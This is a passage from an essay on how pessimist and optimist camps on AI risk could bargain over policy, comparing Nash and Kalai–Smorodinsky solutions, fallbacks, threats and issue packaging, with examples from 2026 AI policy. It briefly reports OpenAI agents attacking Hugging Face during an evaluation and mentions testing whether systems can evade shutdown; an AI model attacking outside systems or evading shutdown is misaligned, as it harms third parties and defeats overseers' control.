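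But the example assumes that the camps start as equals, which the original position doesn't justify. The original position also requires us to know what each camp would have believed before seeing any evidence about the actual world, and which possible worlds to include. The people who proposed this reading say that constructing it is an open problem. Until someone solves that problem, the original position can help us think about weights but can't supply the numbers.

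### Which camps get a seat?

Giving the camps equal seats avoids having to judge how credible they are. This suits parties who have to cooperate but don't accept a common judge, such as two governments. However, it is hard to decide how many camps there are.

Suppose the pessimists split into three factions, one worried about loss of control, one about terrorism and one about the concentration of power, while the optimists stay together. With one seat per camp, the pessimists now have 0.75 of the weight, even if all three factions rank the options exactly as before. In the running case, the Nash answer moves from Conditional to a lottery with a five-sixths chance of Conditional and a one-sixth chance of Halt. The optimists would presumably respond by splitting into factions too.

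Credence weights avoid this problem because the factions have to share the pessimists' original half. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence, and count it as an advantage over the rule of following one's favourite theory. Under that rule, a theory with 60% credence can lose to one with 40% if someone describes the first as two theories with 30% each.

The protection depends on where credence enters the calculation. Kaczmarek and colleagues use it to set each theory's starting share, but then apply the version of Nash bargaining that treats all parties equally. They say the difference from the weighted version is unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when a camp divides. Suppose the fallback is an even lottery between Halt and Proceed, and the pessimists send three identical representatives who share their half of the chances. The unweighted rule then counts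 the pessimists' gain three times in the product and the optimists' gain once. The result shifts from Conditional to about a 95% chance of Conditional and a 5% chance of Halt. The shift is smaller than under equal seats, but the pessimists still gain by splitting.

Philanthropy has a similar difficulty with its worldviews. One critic argues that the usual three categories (long-termist, near-termist for humans only, and near-termist including animals) are badly drawn. They seem to depend on whether we should favour our own species and whether only present beings matter, and the critic doesn't find either question especially uncertain. The critic also argues that a donor who cares about near-term suffering should probably help vast numbers of shrimp before poor people, so near-termism is a poor justification for global health charities.

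The critic would replace the buckets with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in human capacities, and high-impact long shots. A donor's choice among them would then depend on how far she trusts speculative calculations and how much good comes from making people healthier and more capable. These are largely factual questions that reasonable people are unsure about. Other people object that a fund for human capacities would stop helping many of the poorest, and that most donors to health charities think saving a life is good in itself. Even so, the proposal shows that redrawing the worldviews can change their shares. A donor who gives almost no credence to favouring humans would give the old human-only bucket almost nothing, but might give the new capacity bucket a third of her money.

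The two camps in the running case are open to the same criticism. They come from a study that recruited people because they disagreed, so they leave out everyone in between. Suppose a person shares the camps' values and thinks, as the pessimists do, that safety checks would cut the risk by 62%. If she puts the risk of Proceed anywhere between about 2.3% and 8.9%, her first choice is Conditional. The median expert and the median superforecaster in FRI's 2026 survey, at 5% and 2.4%, would both fall in that range, though the comparison is loose because they were estimating the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. A parliament of pessimists and optimists would have no seat for either of them, and would treat Conditional as a compromise when it might be their first choice.

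Supporters of diversification also disagree about which views to admit. Some would admit a view only if it is plausibly well justified, on the grounds that most worldviews aren't and some are evil. Others distrust a test that excludes most of the views people really hold, and think popularity or social harmony should count too. Admission matters less with credence weights, because a view that the decider finds barely credible normally gets very little influence. The fatalists are an exception, because their indifference makes every Nash product zero. Admission matters much more with equal seats, because a fringe group that gets in has as much power as the largest camp.

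### When the weights change the answer

In the running case, the Nash answer is Conditional for any pessimist weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so many disputes about weights don't change the result. The table applies the different bases for the weights to that case. The surveys and forecasts measured other things, so the weights only illustrate how much the choice of basis can matter.

| Basis for the weights | Pessimists' weight | Nash bargaining | Average of original values |
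|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who put the risk at 25% or more | 26% | 87% Conditional, 13% Proceed | Conditional |
| Superforecasters not expecting a positive effect | 30.2% | Conditional | Conditional |
| Experts not expecting a positive effect | 42.5% | Conditional | Halt |
| Equal seats, two camps | 50% | Conditional | Halt |
| Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more | 51% | Conditional | Halt |
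| Members of the public not expecting a positive effect | 58% | Conditional | Halt |
| Equal seats, three pessimist factions | 75% | 83% Conditional, 17% Halt | Halt |
| Record on the Olympiad question | 79% | 70% Conditional, 30% Halt | Halt |
| Size of the stakes | 81% | 62% Conditional, 38% Halt | Halt |

So the experts, the public and a board with equal seats could disagree about the weights and still get the same policy. They would waste time settling whether the pessimists deserve 45% or 55%. Most of the cases that change the answer involve a questionable step, such as counting factions separately or scoring a single forecast. Averaging also gives the same answer over much of the table, but its important threshold is about 35%, between the figures for superforecasters and experts.

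The better the compromise, the more the camps can disagree about their weights without changing the result. With two camps and the rescaled values, Nash bargaining chooses Conditional outright whenever the pessimists' weight lies between one minus the optimists' score for it and the pessimists' own score. If both scores fell from 0.7 to 0.6, this range would shrink from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6. If they fell to 0.5, it would disappear, and any change in the weights would change the result. If both rose to 0.85, Conditional would win outright in every row of the table. Camps that can't agree on their weights may therefore do better to improve the compromise, by working on safety checks that catch more dangers and cause less delay.

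## How far does the result depend on the fallback, the rule and the framing?

A better compromise makes the weights matter less, but three things can still change the result even when both camps have equal weight: what happens if the talks fail, which formula turns the camps' scores into a policy, and which decisions are negotiated together. From here on, each camp has half the weight, and the scores are the rounded ones from the running case (1 and 0 for Halt, 0.7 each for Conditional, 0 and 1 for Proceed) unless the text gives others.

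### What happens without a deal

The fallback rules out any option that would leave a camp worse off than no deal. It also gives better terms to a camp that would lose little if the talks failed.

Since moral theories in one person's head don't really negotiate, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would pick whichever fallback makes the method give sensible answers. Their candidates include each party's worst score and the "random dictator", a lottery that picks each party's favourite option with a probability equal to that party's weight. The fallback could also come from outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing or whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Rethink Priorities suggests two more for a person whose worldviews can't agree. She might be paralysed, so that no worldview gets anything, or follow the worldview she finds most credible.

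In AI policy, "doing nothing" is ambiguous. A regulator who can't decide has in effect chosen Proceed if developers don't need permission, and Halt if they do.

| If there is no deal | Pessimists get | Optimists get | Nash answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp's worst option | 0 | 0 | Conditional |
| Even lottery between Halt and Proceed | 0.5 | 0.5 | Conditional |
| Halt | 1 | 0 | Halt |
| Proceed | 0 | 1 | Proceed |
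| Costly race | 0 | 0.6 | 2/3 Conditional, 1/3 Proceed |
| Certain catastrophe | −3.7 | −20.4 | Halt |

If the fallback is Proceed, the optimists get their best outcome without a deal, so the pessimists can't offer them anything. The pessimists are in the same position if the fallback is Halt.

In the costly race, developers hurry to beat one another. Pessimists find this as bad as Proceed, while optimists think the rush wastes 40% of what Proceed would give them. Let *s* be the chance of Conditional, with Proceed otherwise. The pessimists then gain 0.7*s* over the race, and the optimists gain 0.4 − 0.3*s*. The product of the two gains is largest when *s* is two thirds, which gives pessimists an expected value of 0.47 and optimists 0.8. Conditional would be chosen with certainty only if the race were worth no more than 0.4 to the optimists.

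Certain catastrophe might look like a neutral fallback because both camps value it at −20, though nobody would expect it to follow from failed talks. With this fallback and the original units, the product of the gains is 400 for Halt, 388 for Conditional and 330 for Proceed, so Halt wins, as it does under averaging. The fallback is so bad that the differences between the options are small compared with the total gains, so multiplying the gains gives almost the same ranking as adding them. Using a catastrophe that both camps value equally also restores the common unit that rescaling had removed.

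A remote fallback, such as the worst possible outcome, can badly distort the result when the camps have different values. Suppose that, compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to one worldview and 10 to another, and option B is worth 4 and 6. With the status quo as the fallback, Nash bargaining picks B, because the product of its gains is 24 and A's is 20. Now suppose the fallback is the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 below the status quo for the first worldview, because it cares about suffering everywhere, but only 2 below for the second. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview still prefers B, but a rise from 10,002 to 10,004 is proportionally tiny, so the worldview with more to fear from the fallback has much less influence on the result.

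### Should the status quo count?

For the industry as a whole, today's fallback is probably closest to the race. Developers generally don't need the pessimists' agreement to train a new system, so people who want speed get much of what they want by default. But Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and Altman agreed, which suggests that even some of the people racing would prefer a coordinated slowdown. If so, the race is worth less to them than Proceed would be, and pessimists have something to offer them.

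The fallback varies with who is negotiating. If a company board can't agree to release a model, the default may be not to release it. A law that required a licence before training would move the fallback from the race towards Halt without changing anyone's beliefs or weights. Two camps on a board might therefore care more about who needs whose permission than about how many seats each has.

A fair procedure need not favour the side that the status quo favours. Real negotiators have to take the fallback into account, because optimists won't accept less than they could get by walking away. This explains why optimists would get good terms, but it doesn't show that they deserve them, since the companies' head start is not evidence that the optimists' forecasts are right.

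An official who is deciding alone doesn't have to give the status quo any advantage. If she used Proceed as her fallback because companies were already building the systems, she would endorse Proceed however little credence she gave the optimists. The random dictator lottery is a better choice for her, since it depends only on the camps' weights and their favourite options. But because the lottery already uses the weights, it is unclear whether they should count again in the Nash formula. If pessimists hold 80% of the weight, the lottery fallback gives Conditional a 48% chance when both gains have equal exponents, and 36% when the exponents are weighted too. The worst-option fallback with weighted exponents gives it 67%. The remaining probability goes to Halt in all three cases.

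Rethink Priorities chose proportional shares as its tool's fallback partly because they plausibly model a group whose members control their own money. This helps explain why the tool's delegates rarely found a deal, since most could already fund something that suited them well. A fallback of zero for everybody would produce many more compromises, though many of the delegates involved would have preferred to keep their share.

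### Threats

A camp can also change the fallback deliberately. If the optimists say they will race with fewer precautions without a deal, and the pessimists then rate the race at −0.2 instead of 0, the chance of Conditional falls from 67% to 52%. The pessimists get less safety from the negotiation as their fear of the race grows.

The pessimists could respond by threatening lawsuits, strikes by researchers and a public campaign. Suppose these would reduce the value of the original race to the optimists from 0.6 to 0.4, and its value to the pessimists by 0.1. If the optimists believe the threat, the chance of Conditional rises to 93%, even though carrying out the threat would hurt both camps. If both camps make their threats, the chance is 79%, and a breakdown would now be worse for each camp than the original race.

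The Nash formula treats a fallback that somebody created for leverage the same as one that nobody chose. Rethink Priorities asks whether worldviews should be allowed to extort one another and, if not, how to prohibit it formally, but doesn't settle the question. A partial answer is to define the fallback as what each worldview would do if it expected no negotiation. The organisation's tool works roughly like this, because each worldview's share goes to whatever best serves its original preferences. A worldview then can't gain by threatening to fund something just because another opposes it.

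That is easy to stipulate for imaginary delegates, but on a real board it would be hard to tell a threat from a sincere plan. A researcher who says she will resign if the company proceeds may be bargaining or may simply mean it, and a company may sincerely believe that it has to race if its rivals do. Contracts and laws can remove some threats by penalizing anyone who carries them out, but somebody has to put them in place before the bargaining starts.

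### Other bargaining rules

Even when the camps agree on the fallback, they may disagree about the formula. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different solution for two parties. Each camp's largest possible gain is the most it could gain over the fallback without leaving the other camp below it. The solution is the best option or lottery that gives both camps the same fraction of their largest possible gains.

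In the running case, Conditional gives each camp 70% of its largest gain, so Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both choose it. The two rules differ when the compromise suits one camp better. Suppose the safety checks impose little burden but are not very reassuring, so that Conditional is worth 0.6 to pessimists and 0.9 to optimists. With each camp's worst option as the fallback, Nash bargaining still chooses Conditional outright. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Halt about a 23% chance and Conditional the rest, which makes the result worth about 0.69 to each camp. The total falls from 1.5 to about 1.38 because optimists lose more than pessimists gain.

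The rules differ because they rest on different conditions. Bargaining theorists call Nash's condition about removing losing options "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces it with monotonicity, which requires that a camp not end up with less if new options let it get at least as much as before, whatever score the other camp receives. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no solution meeting the other usual conditions can satisfy both.

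Breaking either condition can have strange results. Take the 23% chance of Halt again, and suppose a new law caps the chance of Halt at 25%. The agreed lottery is still legal, so under Nash's condition it would not change. But the cap lowers the pessimists' best possible result from 1 to 0.7, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts the chance of Halt from 23% to about 3%, and the pessimists lose nearly everything they had won.

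Nash bargaining can also leave a camp worse off when its options improve. Suppose the usual Conditional is worth 0.7 to each camp, and engineers invent new checks that pessimists like as much as Halt and that are worth 0.6 to optimists. Optimists can now do better than before for any given score the pessimists receive. But Nash bargaining selects the new checks outright, so the optimists' score falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would mix the new checks with a 29% chance of Proceed, raising both camps to 0.71. Under Nash bargaining, optimists who foresaw this would have a reason to oppose research into better checks.

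*Fair Bargains* accepts that independence may be a reasonable standard for one person's choices, but doubts that fair arbitration requires it. It quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who says that some writers mistake Nash's conditions for criteria of fairness, and that other bargaining solutions make more sense for that purpose. This seems to favour Nash bargaining for a single undecided official and something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for an arbitrator between real camps. But an arbitrator might still hesitate to use that solution, because a rule that depends on each camp's best possible outcome gives the camps a reason to fight over options that nobody expects to adopt.

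Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention other bargaining rules but don't examine their use under moral uncertainty. One family, the "proportional" solutions, fixes the ratio between the parties' gains, which requires a common unit for measuring them. The pessimists and optimists in the running case share such a unit, so we can compare a rule that equalises their gains with the others.

| Rule | What it seeks | Answer in the running case |
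|---|---|---|
| Sum, in the common unit | Largest total gain | Halt |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Conditional |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each camp's largest gain | Conditional |
| Equal gains, in the common unit | Same gain for each camp | 30% Conditional, 70% Proceed |

All four rules use the same weights, options and fallback (each camp's worst option). The last rule, which equalizes the camps' gains, gives the pessimists a poor deal because they have so much at stake. Moving from Proceed to Conditional is worth 2.98 to them, but no option gives the optimists a gain of more than 0.98, so a fairly small chance of Conditional is enough to make the gains equal. Each camp gains about 0.89, but the pessimists think the resulting policy carries more than a 20% risk of catastrophe.

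### One issue at a time or everything at once?

The answer can also depend on how many decisions the camps negotiate together. Jenny had one choice about killing and another about a donation, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give each theory's values for her four possible plans.

| Plan | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
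| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Tossing a coin for each decision makes all four plans equally likely, so the expected value is 0 under each theory. She has a one-in-four chance of killing somebody and giving the money to homeless people, a plan worth −9 under both theories. If she settles both decisions together, the second plan wins, which is worth 9 under each theory.

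Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that, because nobody can consider every decision together, a usable method's advice shouldn't depend much on where we draw the boundaries of a problem. Nash bargaining fails that test, but ordinary averaging passes it when the theories agree that the issues are separable, since the best choices on each issue then form the best overall plan.

Newberry and Ord describe a matching dilemma for the moral parliament. If the delegates consider one narrow decision at a time, they may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series they could have made. This is because a delegation can't concede a decision it cares little about in return for winning a later one it cares about. Considering more decisions together makes this rarer, but also makes the parliament's verdict harder to work out. Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense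 how broadly to group decisions, which is workable but gives a lot of discretion to whoever draws up the agenda.

Suppose, similarly, that a government has to decide whether to limit the training of new AI systems and whether to speed up the use of existing ones in hospitals. The numbers are again invented. Pessimists get 0.8 of their possible satisfaction from limiting training and 0.2 from slowing hospital use. Optimists get 0.8 from faster hospital use and 0.2 from unlimited training. A coin toss on each issue gives each camp an expected 0.5. A package that limits training and speeds up hospital use gives each camp 0.8, which is better than Conditional.

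The fallback can make separate negotiations even worse. Suppose anybody may train a new system without permission, but hospitals need approval before using one, and these rules stay in force without a deal. If the camps negotiate each issue separately, one camp already has what it wants on each issue and gains nothing by agreeing to a change. Both rules therefore stand, and each camp gets only 0.2. This is the worst combination for the two camps jointly, but they can improve on it only by negotiating both issues together.

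The case for packages is strong when two issues arise together and the camps rank their importance differently. It is much weaker for an agreement covering all of AI policy. Optimists might get faster approvals immediately in return for a promise to limit training for years, which would tempt them to break the promise later. Each extra issue also gives someone another chance to delay a rule that both camps want. For example, both camps might support testing whether a system can evade shutdown, and those tests shouldn't have to wait for a settlement on hospitals.

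John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes giving everybody's values a say in how advanced AI shapes the future, partly to hedge against the wrong moral theory winning. In the discussion that followed, one participant thought the ideal would be a single Nash bargain over everything people value, so that each could trade what mattered less to them for what mattered more, but called this very hard to do. A government that wants some of the benefit could put a few closely related issues into each negotiation and publish its reasons for grouping them before it knows who would gain.

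### Does averaging avoid arbitrary choices?

Defenders of bargaining can reply that averaging also depends on arbitrary choices, such as how to pool probabilities and, if the camps have no common unit of value, how to normalise their values.

Newberry and Ord point out that normalised averaging has its own version of the small-world problem. If we rescale the training and hospital issues separately, each camp gives its preferred choice a 1 and the other a 0, so both issues end in a tie. If we rescale the four packages together, the compromise wins. Using every possible option to set the scale would avoid rescaling for each decision, but someone would then have to decide which options count as possible.

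So the reply is largely right where the camps' values have no common unit, and bargaining is then not much more arbitrary than normalised averaging. The reply is less convincing for a purely factual dispute. Pessimists and optimists who share their values don't need normalisation, and an official with a credence in each camp can use only the arithmetic mean. She still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is compared with success, but that is a real question about values, and a bargainer who wanted to use the common unit would have to answer it too. But she can't work out which fallback to imagine from the risk of AI or the value of avoiding it.

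By contrast, a board that includes both camps doesn't have to use the arithmetic mean, and neither camp has to accept the rule the other proposes. Their fallback, though, is mostly a matter of fact. They can look up who needs permission to train or release a system, and estimate what the other developers would do. If they dislike the answer, they can try to change the law before they bargain.

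## What happens when the choice about AI cannot be divided?

A foundation can split its budget among the camps, but a developer that releases a dangerous system exposes everyone to it, including the people who voted to halt.

One objection to combining policies instead of beliefs is that some choices leave no room for compromise. If one camp thinks it vital to go left at a fork in the road and the other thinks it vital to go right, at least one will regard the decision as a disaster. Supporters of combining policies reply that this happens mainly in toy examples. They argue that real decision-makers nearly always have many strategies to choose from, and that at least one will probably stay close to what each camp wants on the issues it cares about most. They admit they have no algorithm for finding such a strategy, though they think most people understand what a fair compromise is.

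### Halt or Proceed, and nothing else

If Conditional isn't available in the running case, the Nash solution at equal weights is an even lottery between Halt and Proceed, which pessimists see as a 12.5% risk of catastrophe. On the original values, the lottery is worth −2.13 to pessimists and 0.49 to optimists, an average of −0.82. An official who found both camps equally credible would do better to halt than to hold the lottery.

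Two governments that could wreck each other's plans might have a reason to settle the choice by coin toss. Suppose that, on the rescaled values, a breakdown in bargaining is worth 0.2 to each and the toss is worth 0.5. Both then gain by agreeing to the toss, and neither has to accept the other's forecast. This is probably the best defence of the lottery, but it shows only that a toss can be better than conflict, not that a 12.5% risk is sensible to take.

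The truce also might not last, because the losers can reopen a halt the next year, while a catastrophe is permanent. If the camps toss again each time Halt wins, the chance that somebody builds the systems reaches 87.5% after three tosses, and the pessimists' estimate of the risk of catastrophe reaches nearly 22%. The camps would therefore also have to agree on how long a halt lasts, and optimists are unlikely to give up advanced AI for good on a single toss.

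Avoiding randomisation by adopting the lottery's most likely result, as Kaczmarek and colleagues suggested, doesn't help here. Equal weights produce a tie, and a camp with 51% of the weight gets everything.

When the options can't be divided, one camp can sometimes pay the other to accept its choice. Both camps would prefer Halt to the coin toss if pessimists paid optimists an amount worth between 0.49 and 2.13, in units where success with AI is worth 1. A company might accept such a payment for its lost profits. But if success means cures for most diseases, nobody could afford even the minimum, about half the value of success, and the money probably wouldn't go to the patients who would have been cured.

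### How good must a middle option be?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risk very small if they make the right choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

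How much a compromise is worth to pessimists depends on how much risk it removes. In the running case, they think safety checks leave a 9.5% risk, not far below the 12.5% risk from a coin toss between the two extremes. If the checks caused the same delay but left a risk above about 13.6%, pessimists would rather toss the coin. So they prefer a middle option with that much delay only if they think it removes nearly half the danger.

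Some apparent compromises achieve almost nothing. If a developer waits a year and then proceeds exactly as before, pessimists still face a 25% risk and optimists have lost a year of benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar complaint about the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that today's models are much more informative and that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

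### When shares collide

If two camps compromise by dividing a budget, one camp's spending can undo the other's. In an invented example, a foundation has $100 million, and pessimists estimate that every $10 million spent on safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, while every $10 million spent on making AI more capable raises it by one. If the pessimists spend $50 million on safety and the other camp spends $50 million on capabilities, the pessimists would expect the two effects to cancel and the risk to stay the same.

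They would lower the risk by two points with 60% of the budget, compared with ten points with all of it. If capability money had twice the effect of safety money, they would need two thirds of the budget just to stop the risk from rising. Optimists don't have this problem. Safety research doesn't cancel the benefits they are paying for, so half the budget buys them half of what the whole budget would.

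A trade can improve on this. Suppose optimists think that spreading existing AI through hospitals does 80% as much good per dollar as developing new capabilities, and both camps agree that the hospital work adds no risk.

| How the camps spend $100 million | Fall in risk, as pessimists see it | Benefit, as optimists see it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million on safety, $50 million on capabilities | 0 points | 50 |
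| $50 million on safety, $50 million on hospitals | 5 points | 40 |
| $35 million on safety, $65 million on hospitals | 3.5 points | 52 |

Optimists would lose by switching to hospitals, so they have no reason to do it for free. If the pessimists pay them $15 million to switch, both camps do better than when each spent its own half as it liked. The pessimists end up with less money but more influence over what they care about.

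A trade like this is harder to arrange when the same organisation advances both safety and speed. Amodei says Anthropic reduces the risk from the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for speed as well as the race to the top, and that by Amodei's account it could set a good example from second place.

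METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous has to weigh this acceleration against whatever Anthropic's safety work achieves.

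However, the camps may not agree that their shares work against each other. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that somebody builds carelessly or uses maliciously. If he is right, some of the money spent on capabilities also improves safety. A pessimist and an optimist could disagree about whether the same grant raises or lowers the risk.

Control over companies affects outcomes even less proportionally than control over money. If pessimists ran nine out of ten laboratories and the tenth built a dangerous system, the pessimists would still face the whole risk. This is also why a company that wants to slow down has trouble doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

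### The divisible parts of AI policy

Even so, many AI policy choices are matters of degree. For example, people with different worldviews could bargain over the share of research money and computing power that goes to safety, but companies' promises about this share have not been reliable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent systems, and it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague for an outsider to check.

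Conditional promises have had similar trouble. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define a level of risk called ASL-4 by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although its policy still lacked some of the promised detail about ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the new one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Whichever side is right about the wording, Anthropic could change the promise by itself because it had not promised anyone who could refuse the change.

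Restricted release divides access to a system. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before release. By September OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

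People worried about cyberattacks got outside tests and a limit on sales of the most dangerous tools, but they had to accept that OpenAI would finish the model and sell it. OpenAI accepted a delay and gave up the chance to sell the strongest tools widely. Restricting sales would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, however, because they were taking part in an evaluation.

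Governments imposed some of that summer's other limits. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that the model had similar capabilities.

A conditional pause divides time between development and pausing. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. Optimists would lose time only if a model failed. Pessimists would have to trust the tests, since they would get no pause if the tests missed a danger.

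In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about an earlier stage of the problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not a change of pace now. The most worried signatories gave up the demand for an immediate slowdown, and probably gained the support of colleagues who would not have signed a letter demanding one. Signatories who wanted to keep building gave up nothing yet, but they endorsed developing the means to slow down. In terms of the running case, the signatories were trying to make Conditional available.

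Amodei's proposal of September 2026 went further. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Pessimists would get slower progress and outside checks on it, but no halt. Optimists would keep training new models, though more slowly. People worried about China would keep the American lead, since Amodei also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

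The support he got was narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Two of the parties whose agreement mattered most turned it down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

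The companies and the evaluators negotiated terms that show what each side valued. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but kept customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to their independence.

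In a separate review that autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much the company's work was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. A pessimist might accept the second reason but still dislike having to take Anthropic's word for it.

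On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. People who wanted oversight got these commitments in writing, along with a suggestion that the measures might one day become law. They did not get enforcement, because the accord is voluntary (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), or a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accepted some scrutiny and kept their freedom to press ahead.

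These cases all support the claim that real choices have middle options. They are much weaker evidence for weighted bargaining, because nobody gave the camps weights or calculated what each would gain over a fallback. Export controls, fear of legal liability, embarrassing incidents and Anthropic's upcoming stock market flotation could each explain part of what happened. A better test would be whether the terms change when a camp becomes stronger or has less to lose if bargaining fails.

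An argument from October 2025 comes closer to the theory. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged people worried about AI safety to accept federal regulation of the most advanced AI in exchange for a much broader federal override of state AI laws. Leicht thought the safety camp should settle quickly because its position would weaken as child safety and jobs came to dominate the debate and industry money entered elections. Shakeel Hashim disagreed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought voters' worries about AI put the safety camp in a strong position, and he proposed that federal law override state law only on the safety issues it covered. Both sides argued about bargaining power and the fallback, as the theory predicts. Hashim also objected that the broader deal would mean abandoning the safety camp's allies, who would lose state protections without having a say in the negotiations.

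### Who agreed to the risk?

Most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are in the same position as those allies. If a laboratory or foundation runs a moral parliament and gives pessimists half the seats, people outside the organization still haven't agreed to anything. Whoever runs the exercise chooses the delegates, their weights and the fallback, and imagined delegates can't walk out. The exercise may improve a decision by making the people responsible for it take an unwelcome view seriously, but it doesn't give them permission to put others at risk, just as imagining a patient's consent doesn't give a surgeon permission to operate.

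Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and elected politicians have a better claim than he does to speak for the public. The lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), and asked how best to protect the public as the companies race.

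In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo, though survey answers about AI risk can depend heavily on the wording.

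The moral case for such a condition starts from the idea that people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives. We don't let someone play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, even if he promises a large donation to charity should the stranger survive. This argument doesn't depend on the pessimists' estimate of the risk. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, even the optimists' 0.1% amounts to about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion, and the people at risk can't opt out.

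But a right against every imposed risk would forbid driving and flying, so its defenders usually have to allow small risks, or risks that people impose on one another in a practice that benefits them all. Driving might meet both conditions. It is much less clear that AI development does, because a farmer with no internet connection shares the risk of extinction and may get few of the benefits.

The strongest reply is that refusing to build AI also affects people without their consent, since patients who would die during a delay have not agreed to it. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei adds that holding back might leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. If AI would prevent one in a hundred of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. On the optimists' own estimate of the risk, it would then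 be worth waiting up to 13 years to remove it completely. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the longest worthwhile wait falls to about three months.

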